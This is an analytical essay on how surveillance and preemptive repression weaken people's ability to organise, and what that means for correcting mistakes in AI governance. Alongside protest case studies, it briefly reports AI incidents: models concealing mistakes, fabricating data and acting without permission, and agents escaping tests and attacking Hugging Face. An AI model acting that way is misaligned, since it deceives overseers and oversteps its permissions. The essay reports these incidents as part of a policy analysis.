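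Coverage of the investigation claimed more than some of the evidence supports. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, and Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* both describe a system aimed at activists. The advertisement shows that Anthropic considered activism something to track. The hotel story shows that the company monitored at least one protest, though the quoted interview doesn't establish what the protest was about, and the team avoided the crowd and didn't try to stop the protest. Nothing published in these accounts shows that the company deterred anyone from protesting.

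Companies also face threats that they have to take seriously. Anthropic told police that a user had told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and police did not arrest him. In November 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a threat from someone who had been involved with an anti-AI activist group. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it tracked worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", and the newspaper reported that Anthropic already knew of several people involved in incidents it took to the police.

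A company has good reason to keep a file on someone who threatens to shoot somebody. It is harder to prevent that file from growing to include people who only attend the same meetings. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told The Standard that companies risk serious liability if they stay silent and a crime follows, which gives them a reason to report too many people. In the rifle case, Anthropic also declined to give police the messages, citing its own policy. This protected the user's privacy but left the police unable to judge the threat from his own words.

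OpenAI put a more visible kind of pressure on critics in 2025. While defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, it sent subpoenas, legally binding demands for information, to nonprofit groups that had criticised its restructuring plans. NBC News counted at least seven. One subpoena went to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, which was campaigning for an AI safety bill in California. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy delivered it to his home and that it sought his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, said insurers had since refused to cover the organisation.

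Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups, and that such requests were a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief in the case, so some questions were to be expected. A demand for an organisation's contacts with legislators goes further, because it could reveal who is working with whom and make people wary of writing to the organisation. A small group also has to pay a lawyer even if a judge later narrows the demand.

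The cases differ a good deal in what they show:

| Case | Collecting information | Deterring participation | Preventing a protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia police | Shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Licence-plate searches | Shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| French protests | Shown for facial recognition in general and school directories; spyware unconfirmed | Unclear, since turnout counts conflict | Shown for bans, not for AI |
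| Delhi protests | Shown | One student felt intimidated but kept attending | One witness saw detentions at a station |
| Anthropic | Shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| OpenAI subpoenas | Shown, as legal demands | Plausible, from recipients' accounts | Not shown |

### Whether being watched keeps people quiet

A chilling effect occurs when people give up something legal because they fear the consequences. The best-known studies look at the summer of 2013, when Snowden's leaks suddenly made the public aware of the National Security Agency's data collection. The surveillance had not changed overnight, so an abrupt change in behaviour more likely came from awareness of it.

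Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), compared Google searches before and after the leaks. They had people rate search terms by how likely each was to get somebody into trouble. In simplified form,

chilling effect = change in searches for risky terms − change in searches for ordinary terms.

If searches for risky terms fell by 8 percent and other searches by 3 percent, for example, the estimate would be a fall of 5 percentage points. The researchers found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) also found a sudden drop in visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles. Neither study could rule out every other change in people's interests that summer, but together they make a fairly good case that awareness of surveillance affects what people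 read.

In Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016), some participants saw reminders that the government monitors online activity, and then all participants saw an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes. The reminders made some people less willing to comment when they thought most others disagreed with them. This fits Kuran's account of preference falsification, since the people who held back already felt outnumbered. The effect was strongest among those who thought surveillance was justified. Committed activists mostly think it isn't, so they may be harder to silence than the overall result suggests.

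Organising a march is also much harder than commenting on Facebook, and the evidence on how surveillance affects it is mainly testimony. For *The Impacts of State Surveillance on Political Assembly and Association*, Starr and colleagues (2008) interviewed American activists, who said their groups had lost members and trusted newcomers less. ECNL (2025), a European centre for civil society law, gathered evidence from several countries on how surveillance technology affects assembly and association. *Pushed into the Shadows* (2026), by the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights to freedom of peaceful assembly and of association, examines chilling effects on those rights. Testimony can reveal harms that a search engine's data would miss, but it can't show how many people stayed away from a protest because of surveillance. People who believe they have been watched are also more likely to talk about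 surveillance.

A modest chilling effect could still matter if it affected people whose participation a protest needs in order to spread. The earlier example of ten instigators and ninety followers showed that a slightly larger rise in thresholds can determine whether a protest spreads, so an average fall in willingness to speak is, by itself, a poor guide to whether a particular protest will fail. Beraja and colleagues' weather study comes closer to measuring unrest, but it covers China, where people have more to fear from being identified than most French or American protesters do.

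### What courts, elections and the press can undo

Many people would object to comparing these cases with Moscow or Xinjiang, because they see surveillance in a democracy as a mistake that society can correct, whereas in an autocracy it helps prevent correction. Someone whom French police wrongly identify can challenge them in court, criticise them in a newspaper and vote against the government that employs them. The police know this, so they have reasons for restraint even when nobody sues. Glukhin's victory at the European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, had little chance of restraining the Russian police.

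Civic Space Watch lists a case in which a French court ordered the destruction of files on demonstrators in Lille. In Marseille, negotiations with unions led the authorities to greatly narrow a ban they had announced and allow a march in October 2026. Hundreds of thousands of people marched that month under heavy surveillance, whereas almost nobody marched in Belarus in January 2025.

But a court can easily rule too late to help a protest. In 2024 the French government blocked TikTok during unrest in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, and the Conseil d'État ruled only in 2025 that the block had been illegal. La Quadrature du Net thinks the government mainly learned from the judgment how to block a platform lawfully next time. Protest bans create the same problem on a shorter timescale, because a judge who overturns a ban a month later cannot bring back the crowd that would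 have gathered on the day. Police banned a student march planned for 22 October 2026 in Paris only the day before. In *Il y a une criminalisation des voix antifascistes, écologistes et anticoloniales* (Sirvins, 2026), the lawyer Chirinne Ardakani describes the obstacles to challenging such orders.

People can't challenge surveillance they don't know about. Even when they do know, they may struggle to prove harm. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Army's monitoring of civilian political activity because the plaintiffs had shown only a chilling effect, not a specific harm that the monitoring had caused or threatened. The general fear that Stoycheff and others tried to measure is therefore not enough by itself to support a challenge, and proof of a specific harm may be in government files.

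Spanish police got a Catalan protest movement's app taken down years before the courts ended the terrorism investigation into the movement. The movement, Tsunami Democràtic, used the app in 2019 to send people to protest sites. Spain's Civil Guard described the movement as a criminal organisation that promoted terrorism and asked GitHub, which hosted the download, to remove it. GitHub complied. The investigation lasted almost five years, until a procedural ruling ended it in 2024, and Mushro notes that the movement was never convicted of anything. Separately, the Canadian research group Citizen Lab found that someone had targeted at least 65 people connected with Catalan independence, including lawyers, with spyware.

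Specialist oversight bodies can examine secrets that ordinary courts never see. France's commission for overseeing intelligence techniques, for example, asked for central storage of the data that agencies obtain by hacking. Intelligence Online's *Le gendarme des interceptions marque à la culotte le "hacking" des services* (2026) reported that the project was on schedule. Central records should make it easier to check what agencies took. But overseers can become targets. Amnesty International's *Pegasus in the parliament, the EU must act now* (2026) describes a spyware attack on Stelios Kouloglou, then a substitute member of the European Parliament committee investigating spyware. Citizen Lab did not attribute the attack to any government, so the case doesn't prove that a state spied on its own overseers.

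Elections protect unpopular minorities less than they protect large movements, because a government loses few votes by watching people most voters dislike. They also give a government a reason to watch its rivals. LCP's *LFI accuse le gouvernement de détourner le renseignement contre elle* reports that in October 2026 the left-wing party La France Insoumise accused French ministers of turning the intelligence services against it, which the ministers denied. Intelligence Online's *Du 17 octobre à la présidentielle, Bertrand Chamoulaud, patron d'un renseignement territorial* (2026) reports that the head of the police intelligence branch that tries to anticipate outbreaks of public anger is already under pressure, with a presidential election due in 2027. Police can legitimately try to anticipate violence, but the same information would be useful to a government worried about losing an election.

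Reporters have done the most visible work in these cases, obtaining the Philadelphia bulletin and the Rouen documents and watching the cameras in Delhi. But exposure doesn't always change an institution for long. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologised because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on groups including fracking opponents. Fifteen years later, a fusion centre in the same state was collecting posts against data centres.

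Because of these protections, organisers identified by the police in France or the United States usually fare better than those in Russia. The protections are less reliable before a protest, when a few days' delay or one frightened organiser can prevent it. They also apply mainly to governments. The First Amendment doesn't stop a private company from compiling a file on its critics, and voters can't remove the company's head of security. Boguslaw learned about Anthropic's monitoring largely from a publicly available advertisement and podcast, and another company could do the same work without advertising it.

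## What alignment governance loses when people cannot organise

A government that lets people complain but stops them from organising still learns of many of its mistakes, and it can correct any it chooses to. But nobody can make it correct mistakes that benefit the people in charge or that would embarrass them. Suppose a province's software for ranking people by risk keeps flagging those who have complained about the governor. The governor may learn of the error from the first angry letter and be happy to leave it uncorrected.

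A little algebra shows how cheaper repression makes this worse. Rulers who know about a mistake can correct it, put up with whatever protest follows, or stop people from organising one. Let c be what correcting the mistake would cost them and b what they would gain by it. Let p be the damage a protest would do them and r the cost of preventing it. If they choose the cheapest option, they will correct the mistake only when

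c − b < p and c − b < r.

When people in power would gain more from correcting a mistake than it would cost them, they correct it for their own reasons. Otherwise, whether they correct it depends on what other people can do. Suppose faulty welfare software has cut off thousands of claimants. Repaying them would cost the government 3 units more than it would gain, a protest would cost it 4, and preventing the protest would cost it 6. The government repays them because that costs it least. If AI lowers the cost of prevention to 2, the government prevents the protest and keeps the money, even though it knows as much about the fault as before.

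Real governments are less calculating than this, and criticism can hurt them even when nobody protests, for example by embarrassing a minister or putting off investors. Governments that block organising also usually restrict criticism, as the later studies of Chinese censorship showed.

### Popper on bad rulers and Hirschman on voice

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that political theorists since Plato had asked the wrong question when they asked who should rule. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) asked instead how to set up a state so that "bad rulers can be got rid of without bloodshed, without violence". He didn't expect the majority to be right, or even usually right, and he pointed out that the ancient Athenians already knew a popular vote could go badly wrong. He valued elections because they limit the harm a bad ruler can do. According to the Internet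 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, this defence of democracy came largely from his view of scientific method. He held that scientists can never prove a theory, only expose it to tests it might fail. An election similarly puts a government to a test it might fail.

People vote individually and in secret, but they can dismiss a government only if others have already coordinated to start a party, find candidates and convince voters that enough people will support them. Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010) reproduces theses in which Popper called it tyranny when those in power fail to protect the institutions through which a minority can work for peaceful change. By that definition, a ruler who breaks up every opposition group is a tyrant even if they win every vote.

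In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when a company, a club or a state gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and try to change it (voice). Voice includes a letter to the manager, an appeal to the manager's superior, and a public protest. A government that allows letters of complaint but not protests therefore permits some voice, though probably the part it finds easiest to ignore. Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. He observed that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

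### A letter to 2,103 county governments

*Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) measured how much more responsive Chinese county governments are to a complaint when it hints at collective action. Of 2,869 counties, 2,227 had websites where residents could put questions to officials, and the researchers managed to post on 2,103 of them. Each of these counties received a letter from a fictional man asking for help. He and his wife had lost their jobs, and he was supporting a sick mother and a son at school. His residential committee had told him he didn't qualify for Dibao, the national minimum income benefit.

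About a quarter of the counties, chosen at random, received only this letter. In the others, the man added one of three things:

- people around him had the same problem, and without help they would try to work out "what we can do together"
- he would have to report the problem to higher-level officials
- he was a long-standing Communist Party member who had always followed its leadership

| Version of the letter | Letters posted | Counties that replied | Counties that replied in public | Replies with detailed advice |
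|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 519 | 32% | 21% | 91 |
| Hint of collective action | 525 | 42% | 32% | 133 |
| Threat to tell superiors | 531 | 40% | 26% | 121 |
| Claim of Party loyalty | 528 | 36% | 25% | 93 |

The hint raised the reply rate by ten percentage points, an increase of about a third. Most people who commented on the design beforehand had expected such mild wording to have no effect. The threat to tell superiors worked almost as well, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Party membership made no statistically significant difference.

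Officials were also more willing to reply publicly to the hint. About 76 percent of their replies to it were public, compared with 66 percent for the plain letter and 64 percent for the threat. Chen and colleagues suggest that when several people share a grievance, answering once in public is easier than tracking each of them down. An official who fears a report to the province would rather settle the matter quietly.

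These results fit the central argument well. Roughly a third of counties helped somebody who had no means of putting pressure on them, and more did so under pressure from above or below. But the researchers measured replies, which take an official little effort to write, and couldn't observe whether a real family would have received any money. The hint also mentioned other families in need, so some officials may have answered because their advice would be useful to more people.

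The man's hint that he might organise his neighbours could work only because officials didn't know whether it was empty. If software could show them that he had contacted none of his neighbours, they would have less reason to reply. They would still have to worry about their superiors, so a state without any protest could go on correcting junior officials' mistakes. It would have more trouble correcting mistakes made at the top, because the people there have no superiors to whom anyone could complain.

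### Zero-COVID in four steps

China's central government tried from 2020 to stamp out every COVID outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, and Xi Jinping personally backed this zero-COVID policy. It prevented a great many deaths at first, but became much harder to defend in 2022, once the Omicron variant spread too easily to contain and vaccines were widely available.

Noticing the mistake was easier than correcting it. Shanghai's 25 million residents were locked down for about two months that spring, and many struggled to get food. In May the head of the World Health Organization said publicly that the policy was not sustainable.

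Spreading word of it was harder. Censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media, along with a video of Shanghai residents' phone calls and pleas that people kept reposting in altered forms. Almost everyone already knew that lockdowns were miserable, but they needed to know whether other people had also had enough.

On 24 November 2022, ten people died in a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had stopped the residents from escaping, which officials denied. The deaths gave people in distant cities the same event to react to at the same time, which helped them agree on a response. Most wanted the Covid controls to end, while some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down.

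*Connective action and digital repression during China's COVID-19 protests* (2026) identified 13,557 Twitter accounts involved in coordinated sharing, meaning that they posted the same material in step with one another. Among posts that supported the protests, criticism of the COVID policy was shared most widely in all three languages studied. Other accounts worked against the protests, mostly by posting distracting or demoralising material. China blocks Twitter, so the study covers Chinese people abroad and those who got round the block much better than it covers the crowds in the street. Some accounts that posted in step may also have belonged to a single operator rather than to separate people coordinating with each other.

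Finally, crowds gathered in many cities over the weekend of 26 November, and on 7 December the government dropped most of its controls.

It is disputed whether the protests caused China to abandon zero-Covid. The timing suggests that they did, since within a fortnight the government gave up a policy it had defended for nearly three years. But it had already issued twenty measures loosening the rules on 11 November, before the fire that set off the protests. The policy was also failing to contain infections, which had reached record levels, and local governments were running short of money for testing. European officials said that Xi told the president of the European Council on 1 December that the protests were the work of frustrated students and that Omicron was less deadly, so both considerations may have influenced him.

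The protests in China probably affected the timing of the policy change more than its direction. They made it politically riskier to tighten controls again when infections rose, as the old policy required, and they showed local officials that enforcement could set off more protests. Because the government made a single national decision, there is no comparable case without protests to test this against.

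Both readings are compatible with the central argument. If the protests mattered, the government corrected a mistake it had known about for months only after people organised. If they didn't, it corrected the mistake when it chose to, after many more months of lockdowns. Because the argument fits either reading, the case is poor evidence that it is true, but the case does show that the delay had little to do with a lack of information.

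### What each part of alignment governance needs

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers holding it back if they see signs of trouble, by choice or because someone makes them. A willing developer can do this without any outside pressure. Somebody else has to require it of an unwilling one, and the usual means of doing so differ in how much coordination they take:

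| Mechanism | What one person or company can do alone | What takes coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Incident disclosure | Publish its own incidents | Making companies publish incidents they would rather hide |
| Whistleblowing | Reveal what an employer is hiding | Protecting and backing up whoever reveals it |
| Journalism | Investigate and publish | Getting a response from someone who can ignore the story |
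| Joint action by staff | Object individually | Everything beyond that |
| Public campaigns | Start one | Giving it enough members to matter |
| Elections | Cast a vote | Putting up a candidate who would act |
| Courts | Sue over a specific legal wrong | Sustaining a long case on behalf of many people |
| Agreements among companies | Slow down alone and lose ground | Slow down together |

OpenAI began publishing incident reports more systematically in September 2026. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) describes models that tried to conceal mistakes, fabricate data or act without permission during training or evaluation. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October,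 involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they occurred, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI needed nobody's cooperation to publish these reports, and even a government that banned every demonstration might welcome them. But OpenAI decides what goes into them, and readers can't count the incidents it missed or left out. When it published the first six, the company said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Where people cannot organise, a reader who agrees can say so but can't slow the scaling.

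Employees can reveal what their company does not disclose. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the people building these systems sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 percent. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) is scornful of all this and regards talk of extinction as Anthropic's marketing.

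Coxon's warning concerned what colleagues believed, not a concealed wrong, so it wasn't strictly whistleblowing. It still shows why one person's warning is seldom enough. Outsiders can dismiss a single departing employee as disgruntled, though Hubinger's reply made that harder. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon combined exit with voice. This draws attention, but an employee can do it only once, and it leaves one fewer worried person inside the company. If the most worried researchers keep leaving, those who remain will find it harder to object together.

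Journalists can collect objections from people who won't give their names. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside both companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

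An employee who reads this learns that others are worried and that the whole company has probably read the same story. But they don't learn which colleagues are worried, which they would also need to know to act together. Public oversight would also weaken if companies kept their best models for internal use, as some of their staff have proposed, because outsiders would have no chance to notice what goes wrong with them. Noticing errors, the first step in correcting them, would then depend on employees, the companies' own reports, and any inspectors the law lets in.

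Employees of the leading AI companies did act together in July, when they published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives an early count of the signatures, which later reached 1,171. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. It said every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Private emails to a senator would not have established that common knowledge.

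The letter is a weak test of whether staff can oppose their employers, because Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it too, so their employees were unlikely to lose their jobs for signing. The signatories also asked the government to develop tools for slowing down, but the letter didn't commit anyone to using them. Refusing to train a model would take far more courage, and probably a promise from much of the team to refuse as well.

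Public campaigns depend on numbers even more than staff letters do, because most of their members have no special knowledge or position to bargain with. This makes them the most exposed to preemptive repression. A police bulletin that treats lawful protest against data centres as a warning sign matters more to them than to a company publishing its own incidents. The Chinese experiment is somewhat encouraging for campaigners, because officials responded to a hint that a few neighbours might take some unspecified action.

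Most of the coordination an election needs happens before polling day. Someone who cares mainly about AI has a single vote, which must also cover taxes, schools, foreign policy and everything else. Unless an organised group persuades a party to take up AI, that voter may have no candidate to support. Popper had a related worry about coalition governments, in which each party can blame the others and voters can't tell whom to dismiss. Responsibility for an AI failure could be just as hard to assign if a developer, a customer and a regulator had all approved the system.

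Courts are more open to individuals. One person with a good claim can force a large company to answer it, and in a class action a few named people can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, most of whom never need to meet. But courts can only deal with breaches of the law, and much of what worries staff at AI companies is lawful.

### When the law forbids companies to coordinate

Four subscribers to AI chatbots filed a class action in September 2026 challenging a possible slowdown. On 12 September Amodei had published an essay urging companies to cooperate in slowing AI's advance so that safety work could catch up. Within a day Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes one prominent exception, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had objected two days before.

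The subscribers sued all four companies on 18 September. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less, and the suit alleges that the companies made such an agreement and that it reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the suit also cites the public staff letter from July, which created common knowledge among employees, as evidence that coordination had begun months earlier.

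The subscribers object to a private agreement among companies, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if self-serving deals between powerful companies controlled its safety, so both sides in the case say they are trying to prevent the same disaster. The agreement is only alleged, and a court might well decide that four executives did not make one by praising one another's ideas in public.

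Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety discussions. Altman thought the companies could start without one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". A slowdown that protects the public can also protect the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed slowing it.

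Chwe distinguishes coordination problems from free riding, and whether a promise to slow down would hold depends on which of the two companies face. Suppose a company gets a payoff of 10 if every company slows down, 0 if none does and −5 if it slows down alone. If racing ahead of the others would bring it 7, it will slow down as long as it trusts them to do the same, and public promises may be enough. If racing ahead would bring it 15, it will break its promise, and so will the rest, unless somebody can check on them and punish cheating. Companies that punished one another for improving their products too quickly would look much more like a cartel than companies that only made promises, so they would need the government most in this second case.

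Unlike the repression in Moscow or Xinjiang, antitrust law openly restricts a few very powerful companies for the benefit of their customers, and the companies can argue their case before a judge or ask Congress to change the rules. But it can still prevent a correction that might be worth making. People can coordinate to correct mistakes or to fix prices, so a society that wants more correction has to decide who may coordinate, about what, and under whose supervision.

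### Regulators, mistaken crowds and fast failures

Many AI mistakes can be corrected without public pressure. Engineers fix most faults before anyone outside hears of them, and regulators can act without public protest. Parekh writes that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. The Chinese experiment also supports this objection, because threatening to report officials to their superiors influenced them about as much as hinting at collective action.

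But expert oversight, like the threat to tell superiors, works only on mistakes that somebody higher up wants corrected. In September President Trump rejected the AI companies' own calls for regulation and, Fortune reported, described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". A government may have good reasons both to restrain AI companies in June and to refuse to regulate them in September. People who think either decision was wrong can't overrule it with expertise. They have to persuade enough others to make the government pay attention.

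People who organise may also be wrong. Protesters in China wanted the zero-COVID controls to end, and the government ended them at the start of winter, when only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster vaccine. Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, estimated that about 1.87 million more people than usual died over the following two months, though the true figure could be less than half or more than double that. The protesters hadn't asked for an unprepared reopening, and the government could have vaccinated more old people earlier in the year. Still, a sudden concession to a crowd can be a dangerous way to correct a mistake. Customers might similarly campaign for the release of an AI model that its developers consider unsafe, or voters might demand a faster AI race against a foreign rival.

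Popper would reply that no procedure reliably gives the right answer, so people should keep the ability to reverse a bad decision. This is convincing for most laws and governments, but less so for errors that can't be undone, such as releasing a dangerous model or locking in a regime that nobody can remove. Even then, leaving the decision to a few officials doesn't make it easier to reverse, and it gives fewer people a chance to spot the problem beforehand.

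The hardest difficulty is speed, because no campaign, election or lawsuit could stop an attack that unfolds over a weekend. Trent recounts Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By comparison, OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two critical incidents, and China took most of a year to abandon zero-COVID after the Shanghai lockdown.

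Public pressure has to come earlier, to get companies to test models, limit what agents can reach and prepare to shut them down. Smaller failures can give people a reason to demand these precautions. Before Amodei gave his warning, agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Such failures help only if they come before larger ones and the public hears about them in time. Otherwise, a government may conclude that it has to catch dangerous uses of AI as they happen, which would mean monitoring the people who use it, including the government's critics.

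## Whether surveillance for safety can leave room for dissent

The best argument for monitoring everyone is that technology might one day let almost anyone kill millions of people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

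Nuclear weapons are his example of a near miss. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose that passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. No government could have collected all the glass and batteries, and the secret would have leaked. Eventually somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

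According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He thinks the present world is vulnerable because states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

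If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, police may have to stop people before they act. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of its economic output if the cost fell to about 140 dollars per person per year. For eight billion people, that is about 1.1 trillion dollars a year. The 140 dollars is an assumption, and nobody has costed such a system in detail.

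False alarms would be a harder problem than money. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction. At one in a million, there would be 8,000 such people in the world. He thinks that, after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. That ratio would put 800,000 innocent people in prison, and even achieving it would require software that wrongly flagged only one person in 10,000.

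Bostrom warns that such surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. Building the system in advance and leaving it switched off would reduce the harm, but he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later ruler could switch it on. He considers it anyway because a new danger might leave only hours or days to respond. He offers the argument as one reason in favour of surveillance, to be weighed against others, not as a recommendation. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, described the idea as his plan, but after an exchange about this point its writer conceded that the description was "a little sloppy".

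Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone opposes, which would exclude most political protest. But tags that can detect a bomb plot could also overhear people planning a strike, and a government could target the strikers by changing the software's instructions. If the system turned out to be a mistake, people who wanted to dismantle it would have to organise while wearing the tags. The system would also do little about dangers from governments themselves, and Bostrom notes that stronger social control may have made past wars between states worse. The case for the panopticon therefore depends on private plotters being more dangerous than whoever controls the tags, and nobody has a good way to compare the two.

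### Watching chips instead of people

Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. The equivalent for AI is to monitor large computing clusters. Training the most powerful models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a person with a dangerous idea.

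*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could check that nobody was using such chips for a forbidden training run. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The developer would keep records showing which training run each snapshot came from, and inspectors would check the snapshots from a sample of chips against those records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips secretly. The design leaves out ordinary computers and is meant to keep developers' models and data confidential.

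Inspectors would need only a small sample because a large training run occupies so many chips. If the run uses a share f of all the chips and inspectors check k of them at random, then

chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a forbidden run used 10,000 of a million chips, checking 300 chips at random would catch it about 95 percent of the time. Checking 300 people at random in a city of a million would find a lone plotter only 0.03 percent of the time, so the police would have to watch nearly everyone to catch the plotter reliably.

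Monitoring hardware can reveal that somebody is training a large model, but not what people do with a model that already exists. As training methods improve, developers also need fewer chips to train an equally capable model, so governments would have to keep lowering the number of chips that triggers an inspection. If they lowered it far enough, they would be inspecting universities, small companies and eventually private individuals.

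Monitoring how a model is used means monitoring the people who use it. An AI company that looks for requests about making a virus has to scan conversations that may also include a worker asking how to organise a strike. How much room this leaves for dissent depends largely on whether the company blocks the dangerous answer and keeps no other record, or stores every conversation, which the police can later demand.

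### Limits on cameras and data

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need advance approval from a court or independent authority. The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security.

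The ban also covers only live identification. Police who film a march and search the footage that evening face weaker restrictions, though the result for the marchers may be much the same. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, for example, police started from pictures already online.

The Act's ban on predictive policing is narrow. It forbids police from using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, so a system that also uses verifiable facts linked to a crime may be legal. And because the ban concerns crime, it may not cover software that predicts who will attend a lawful demonstration.

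Hungary tested these limits almost immediately. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify attendees, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about 500 euros). Lawyers and rights groups argued that the law violated the AI Act, but the Act did not stop it from passing. Well over 100,000 people still marched in Budapest that June, with the mayor's support. The police later said they would not punish the participants, whom the size of the crowd seems to have protected at least as well as the Act did.

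American law leaves a different gap by letting government agencies buy personal data without a warrant. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to close it, but the Senate did not pass the bill. Montana adopted restrictions in 2025, though a state law can't bind federal agencies. A ban on purchases would keep police from buying data to list everyone who went to a meeting. It would not stop companies from collecting the data, and police could still get a warrant for a particular person's records.

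### Encryption and narrow questions

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipients read a message, so the company that carries it has nothing readable to hand over. There is good evidence that this works against legal demands. When a US grand jury subpoenaed the makers of the messaging app Signal in 2016, they could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected. Signal had also chosen not to keep records of users' contacts, which encryption alone would not have hidden.

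Encryption doesn't stop informers or spyware. Bostrom points out that it would be useless in his panopticon, because the authorities could watch people type.

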